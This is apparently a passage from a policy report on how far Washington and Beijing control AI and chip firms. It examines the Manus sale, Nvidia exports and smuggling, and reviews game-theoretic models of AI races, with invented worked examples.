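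By this report's definition, Manus's home state was Singapore when Meta bought it. Beijing's order still worked, which suggests that a government can keep its hold over a firm's people and technology after the firm's headquarters moves abroad. Meta complied too, although it is an American company and China blocks its social networks. It sells a lot of advertising to Chinese exporters, so it had something to lose by refusing. In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's terms, China was acting as the hegemon.

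The Manus case is good evidence of state control because Beijing and the company's owners wanted different things. Manus had been worth about $500 million before the sale, so Beijing's order took roughly $1.5 billion of gains away from its owners. The order will also affect other founders, because leaving China and selling to an American buyer is now a much less valuable alternative to doing what Beijing wants.

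Yet before Beijing stopped it, Manus had taken American money, moved abroad, dismissed its Chinese staff and sold itself. A company that simply carried out state policy would not have done any of these things.

### Do Chinese firms just carry out state policy?

Many American arguments about chips assume that Chinese firms pursue their government's aims. If they do, a model of rivalry could treat Alibaba as part of the Chinese government and count every sale to Alibaba as a sale to Beijing. But Beijing's control over Chinese firms looks more mixed when scored on William Norris's five factors, which were used earlier to judge Washington's control over Nvidia. The scores are again rough judgments.

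| Factor | Beijing and its large AI companies | Washington and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Market structure | Favourable, since a few companies want most of the chips | Favourable |
| State unity | Unclear, since officials rarely disagree in public | Poor |
| Goal compatibility | Mixed, since both want strong Chinese AI but prefer different chips | Mixed |
| Reporting relationship | Strong for imports, which buyers must justify | Weak |
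| Relative resources | Favourable at the border, weaker abroad | Depends on the office |

State unity is the hardest to score. Beijing went from a ban to approvals to a small quota in ten months, which looks no steadier than Washington's record. *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* (Liu) reports that the industry ministry has also signalled that it could let some companies buy another Nvidia chip, designed for professional workstations. These changes could come from disputes between ministries or from a united government responding to a shortage. If the same question arose about Washington, congressional hearings and leaks would help to answer it.

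Few H200s entered China after American officials had approved hundreds of thousands, which is the clearest sign that Chinese companies complied with Beijing. The companies wanted the chips, but Beijing's refusal kept most of the chips out. Nvidia's demand for full payment upfront may also have deterred some buyers.

There is also evidence that companies bargain with Beijing. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that they were still asking for more than twice as many foreign chips as the July quota allowed. But this is a case of hidden information, because companies know their own needs better than officials do. A company that expects officials to halve its request has good reason to double it. The requests therefore show that the companies wanted Nvidia's chips, but not how many they needed.

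DeepSeek's return to Nvidia's chips is mixed evidence that it defied Beijing, because it tried Huawei's first, as Beijing would have wished. Smuggling is weaker evidence of defiance. It breaks American law, but most of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate probably arrived before Beijing told companies to stop buying, and officials may have been content to let them in. C4ADS found that restricted chips were probably reaching Chinese universities, most of which are public, so state institutions seem to have been among the users.

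Data centres abroad are harder to classify. When ByteDance rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, it gets the computing power it wants without bringing foreign chips into China. This undercuts the aim of the American controls but doesn't necessarily defy Beijing, which may prefer it to imports. But Beijing loses some control, because the computers are on foreign soil, where another government can inspect them or the United States can cut off the supply of new chips.

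Beijing's control seems stronger than Washington's in two respects. First, Beijing can get results without a published law. Chinese companies largely stopped buying when regulators told them to, while Nvidia refused to pay Washington's 15% revenue share without a statute. Second, Beijing stopped a company that had already moved abroad from selling itself to a foreign buyer. Washington has forced Chinese owners to sell American companies, including the dating app Grindr in 2020, but those companies were still in the United States.

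Beijing has no obvious advantage over Washington in controlling trade at its own border, since Nvidia also obeyed Washington's orders to stop selling particular chips. Beijing is weaker where its companies need something that China can't yet make. It can forbid them to buy Nvidia's H200, but it can't order Huawei to produce an equal chip, and if it holds its AI companies back for too long, it loses some of the capability that the policy is meant to build. Washington rarely faces this problem with Nvidia, which has plenty of other customers when the government forbids a sale.

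The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres could make Beijing's choice about chip imports harder. If Chinese companies can no longer rent enough good chips in Malaysia, they will ask to import more, and each refusal will harm China more than it did when the companies could rent them abroad.

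## Race models in which firms are separate players

Most formal models of an AI race represent each side as a single player that makes all its decisions. They leave out cases where Washington can't decide what Nvidia sells or Beijing can't decide which chips Alibaba uses.

### One player on each side

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. Here e is the *enmity* between teams, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as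 bad for a team as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team wins and its safety level is

Δ / e

where Δ is its lead over the second team. (If Δ is larger than e, the leader chooses full safety.) Suppose, with invented figures, that Δ is 0.3 and e is 0.6, so the leader's safety is 0.5. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would give it a payoff below 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to cut corners. If the lead shrinks to 0.15, the leader's safety falls to 0.25, and the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

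Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses runs no such risk but is less likely to win. The outcome depends on the lead Δ and on three other numbers:

- W is how much better it is to win than to lose safely.
- C is the cost of a catastrophe, where winning safely is worth 1.
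- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the values used in one of the paper's figures, two equally capable states both race if C is below about 1.6. If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each wants to do whatever the other does, so the result depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

Armstrong and colleagues don't specify what a team is, and later researchers have read their model in different ways. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies its equations to firms, while the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes it as a model of countries. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the state decides. They acknowledge that real policy comes out of "nested games"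 within each nation, though their example is American elections rather than companies. Abraham and colleagues, whose own model also has two countries, make this assumption most explicitly. They leave out firms' tactics and "assume that countries guide these choices".

The choice of players in a race model matters because firms and states want different things. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximizing firms. The model assumes that a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its competitor's at a lower rate β, so both firms earn more when both advance equally. The ratio β/α plays the same role as the rivalry weight ψ. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The results would apply only if both states could gain from advancing together, and they can't both gain power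 relative to each other.

### States, firms and a contest

A nested model has players at both levels and three stages:

1. Each state sets rules on what firms may sell or buy.
2. The firms choose the sales that earn them the most under those rules.
3. The two states' capabilities decide the contest between them.

Solving the model starts with the last stage. Assume the home state's chance of winning is its capability divided by the sum of both capabilities. With invented capabilities of 10 for the home state and 4 for the rival, the chance is 10/14, or 71%. If a firm then sells chips to the rival, adding 2 to the rival's capability and 0.5 to the home state's, the chance falls to 10.5/16.5, or 64%. To stay at 71%, the home state would have to gain 5 from the sale, because 15 to 6 is the same ratio as 10 to 4.

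That comparison leaves out the firm's profit. At the second stage, the firm sells if its margin is positive. If the margin is $10 billion, the home state must decide at the first stage whether that is worth a fall of 7.8 percentage points in its chance of winning. A state that counts the whole margin as a benefit should forbid the sale if it values winning at more than about $128 billion.

In this contest, a state that cares only about its chance of winning has a ψ equal to the ratio of its capability to its rival's, which is 2.5 here. A leader therefore has a reason for a ψ above 1, since equal gains on both sides reduce its chance of winning. But this result depends on the formula. Roussel and colleagues use a logistic curve, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two capabilities rather than their ratio, and nobody knows which formula describes AI better.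 On the logistic curve, equal gains change nothing, so ψ is 1 and the home state has to gain only 2 to make up for the sale. If the home state's chance also starts at 71% on this curve, the sale lowers it to 67% instead of 64%.

In both formulas, anything that raises one state's chance of winning lowers the other's. Two states that cared only about winning and agreed on the facts would therefore never both want the same sale. Yet in January 2026 the United States opened the way for H200 exports to China, and China approved purchases. Either at least one of them cared about something besides winning, such as money, or they disagreed about who would gain from the sales in the long run.

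If the home state can stop any sale it dislikes, the nested model gives the same result as a model with one player on each side. Separate firms change the result only when the state's control is incomplete. Suppose the state forbids the sale but smugglers still deliver half the chips, which adds 1 to the rival's capability and nothing to the home state's. The chance of winning is then 10/15, or 67%, so the ban prevents only about two-fifths of the loss. Firms can also affect the result by lobbying to change the rule.

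### When firms narrow the gap

In the example, the firm's profitable sale narrows a gap that its home state wants to keep. This happens in practice only if the chips add substantially to the rival's capability and the home state objects to the sale.

Chinese developers are short of compute partly because of export controls and partly, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, because they lack capital. A start-up that can't afford more chips gains little from being allowed to buy them. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in a single year.

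Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that the controls didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. It attributes this to better memory management and synthetic data rather than the most advanced chips. The example is weaker evidence against the controls than it seems, because DeepSeek's H800s were nearly as good as the chips sold in America, but it does suggest that capability grows more slowly than compute.

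Suppose capability grows with compute raised to the power 0.3 (an invented figure). A rival with a twenty-fifth of the home state's compute would then have 38% of its capability, or roughly 4 to the home state's 10. Doubling the rival's compute would raise its capability from 4 to about 4.9 and lower the home state's chance of winning from 71% to 67%. A sale that doubles the rival's stock of chips would therefore narrow the gap much less than one would expect from counting chips. The exponent would be higher if power depended mostly on how many copies of a model a country can run.

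Showing that the home state objected is harder. The Trump administration wanted the H200 sales, so Nvidia wasn't narrowing the gap against its wishes, although many members of Congress objected. Smuggled chips and the chips that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia before the November 2026 rule are better examples, because firms earned money from transactions that the government either forbade or later tried to stop.

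### Promises a state can't keep

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a government bargains with other governments and also has to win approval at home. He distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it gains by doing so, from *involuntary defection*, in which it can't deliver what it promised because it fails to win that approval. Putnam was mostly thinking of legislatures and interest groups, but something similar could happen in an AI race if a state sincerely promised to slow down and its firms didn't.

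The RAND model is a convenient way to see how much this matters. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first country to build artificial general intelligence gets A and the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either of them accelerates. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x of coming first. The advantage from accelerating is therefore

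g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If g is larger than c, both countries accelerate, even though both would be better off if neither did. If g is smaller than c, both can keep to the baseline, as long as each expects the other to.

Abraham and colleagues don't include disobedient firms, but it is easy to add them. Suppose the rival state promises restraint and its firms accelerate anyway with probability q. Keeping to the baseline gains the home state c − g if those firms comply and costs it g if they don't. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only if

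q < 1 − g/c

With invented values of A = 10, B = 4, x = 0.3 and c = 2, g is 1.2 and the limit on q is 40%. If c is 1.3, the limit falls to about 8%. Two states that both want restraint could therefore still race because neither trusts the other to control its firms.

The US government can stop a known company from offering a finished model, as its order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that its legal powers survived the end of the Diffusion Rule. But an agreement to slow down would also have to cover training inside the company, which is much harder to observe. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint between firms is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them. The longer the delay, the further a firm can get ahead before its competitor responds. A government that monitors only released products would face the same delay.

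Firms may also want to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slowing down could be in a firm's interest because a disaster would end its profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium (an outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone). At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. If the danger is high, a state's firms might therefore be willing to keep the state's promise.

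CNAS (2026) notes that the concentration of market power affects how well the US government can guide private developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts them from safety towards speed. In its model, firms may race to build artificial general intelligence even when they expect building it to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Such firms could welcome a rule that bound all of them, and the state's promise would then be easier to keep.

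A state that wants to race could promise restraint and then blame its companies for breaking the promise. A rival can't easily tell this from involuntary defection, in which the state tries to keep its promise but can't control its companies. The excuse would be harder for Beijing to use after it undid Meta's purchase of Manus, and for Washington after its order to Anthropic, because both governments showed they can overrule companies. Open weights are a more believable excuse, since neither government can recall them once they are released.

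### Customers on both sides

A firm that sells to both states loses money when their relations worsen, so it has a reason to lobby for better ones. Successful lobbying lowers the enmity e in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the example with a lead of 0.3, lowering e from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.6. But the firm's sales may also narrow the lead, and if it falls to 0.25, the leader's safety returns to 0.5. The sales make the race safer only if they reduce enmity by a larger proportion than they reduce the lead.

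There is little evidence of a calming effect on the rivalry. Nvidia's lobbying may have helped loosen the limits on chip quality, but its warnings about Huawei appeal to the rivalry rather than calm it.

Other firms have reasons to emphasise the rivalry. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a hearing in 2025 that "the way to beat China in the AI race is to outrace them", not to regulate developers as Europe does. An AI developer with no Chinese customers loses little by repeating this argument, and may get looser rules or a defence contract. Whether firms raise or lower enmity therefore depends on which of them have the most influence.

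Bova and colleagues analyse a more direct way for firms to reduce enmity, a *windfall clause*, in which firms promise to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If every firm pledges half, and values the donations as highly as its own success, the clause halves the enmity between them. In the example, e falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the leader chooses full safety. This might work between firms that compete for money, but it would do little for a state that fears its rival's army, because the rival would keep the technology after its firms had given away the profits.

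### Does a narrower gap make the race more dangerous?

Armstrong and colleagues' formula implies that any sale that narrows the leader's advantage makes a disaster more likely. In other models, this holds only under some conditions, or the opposite holds.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the race. Their *decisiveness* parameter measures how reliably the better performer wins. States that discover they are close in capability cut safety drastically, while states that discover they are far apart compete less. Armstrong and colleagues had found that knowing everyone's capabilities was always more dangerous than knowing nobody's. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead compare public knowledge with each state knowing only its own capability, and find public knowledge more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive.

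Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds a case in which a narrower gap between rivals is safer. If two states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard will gamble on a risky technology because it has no other way to win. If it catches up, the shared risk falls. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't gamble while it is behind, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

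The formulas in Roussel and colleagues' appendix can give either answer, depending on C. This table compares the percentage chance of a catastrophe with a large lead and with no lead, again using W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Lead of 0.3 | No lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leader pauses, laggard races: 2.7% | Both race: 15% |
| 2 | Leader pauses, laggard races: 2.7% | Both pause: 0%, or both race: 15% |

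With a large lead, the leader can pause, and the laggard wins only 18% of the time. At C = 1, closing the gap makes a catastrophe more than five times as likely. At C = 2, closing it could remove the danger or increase it, depending on whether the two states trust each other. Chip sales that strengthened the laggard would then be dangerous unless there were an agreement, in which case they might help.

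A deal might also work while one side is behind. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether this can prevent a race depends partly on the size of the gap between the rivals. The pact is harder to carry out in the nested model, because companies own many of the discoveries America would share. The government would have to buy those discoveries or force the companies to hand them over, and a company that expected this might invest less in research.

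### Games with people in the roles

In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players represent both governments (the United States and China) and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all of which try to develop transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. An expert in eliciting judgments questioned the three senior facilitators about the patterns they had noticed.

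Several of those patterns bear on the nested model:

- Players typically formed blocs by nationality, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese companies with China.
- Companies emphasised safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally.
- Cooperation usually came only from the top, through nationalisation or public–private partnerships. Nationalisation was easier in China, and partnerships were easier in the United States.
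- Even when players had agreed to slow down, deception was common.
- Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and the losing bloc sometimes used force to stop the winner from deploying it.

The gap between what companies told governments and what they did is a form of hidden action, and it makes involuntary defection more plausible. The national blocs are evidence against the idea that companies calm the rivalry. They also suggest that a model with one player per side may be adequate for the last stage of a race, when a company needs its government's protection more than it needs foreign customers.

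These findings are the facilitators' impressions rather than counts of what happened in each game. The facilitators also help run the game, and its purposes include raising awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so players may have expected a dangerous race and acted accordingly. The companies the paper names are mostly AI developers, and a player in Nvidia's position, with a large market in each bloc, might have behaved differently. A player who gives up an imaginary market also has no shareholders to answer to.

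Another weakness of role-playing is that participants may struggle to think like the people they play. The facilitators noticed that even American participants found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Participants may find it at least as hard to play the Chinese leadership or a chipmaker's board.

### The missing model

As of late 2026, there seems to be no formal race model in which both states and firms make their own choices. Fudenberg and Koh describe none in their summary of earlier work on AI races. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the government can regulate firms or build AI itself, but it has no rival state. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes two competing nations at three levels, but treats the lower levels as ways for each nation to build its power. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model of economic coercion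 includes a state that steers foreign firms, but no race.

*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, has the closest model, though it is set out in words rather than equations. A government regulates a technology within its borders. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity to a laxer country and keep serving the same customers from there. The government can accept the move or extend its law abroad. Companies can also share their gains with the laxer country, which gives it a reason to stay lax.

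This sequence fits the chip rentals in Malaysia and Washington's later rule on foreign data centres. A nested race model should therefore let firms choose where to do business as well as what to sell. Lancieri and colleagues also expect that some countries may accept worse AI models in exchange for a better relative position, as a state with a high rivalry weight would.

### Measured and assumed numbers

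Anyone who builds a nested model will need values for its parameters, and most of the important ones have no measurements behind them.

| Quantity | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|
| Firms' sales and profits | Company accounts |
| Compute on each side | Estimates from production and trade, least certain for smuggled chips |
| Quality of AI models | Test scores, which don't measure national power |
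| Risk of catastrophe from racing | Surveys of researchers |
| Enmity (e), winner's advantage (W) and cost of catastrophe (C) | Assumption |
| Decisiveness, or uncertainty about the race (σ) | Assumption |
| Effect of a chip sale on the chance of winning | Assumption |

Even the figures based on some evidence can be uncertain. Roussel and colleagues chose a 15% risk because, in surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. They also report that median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%. If the risk from racing were 5%, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before, the catastrophe cost at which two equal states could agree to pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

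Whether governments put C above or below such a threshold is unknown. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments have set up. These are signs of growing concern, but they don't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against losing to its rival.
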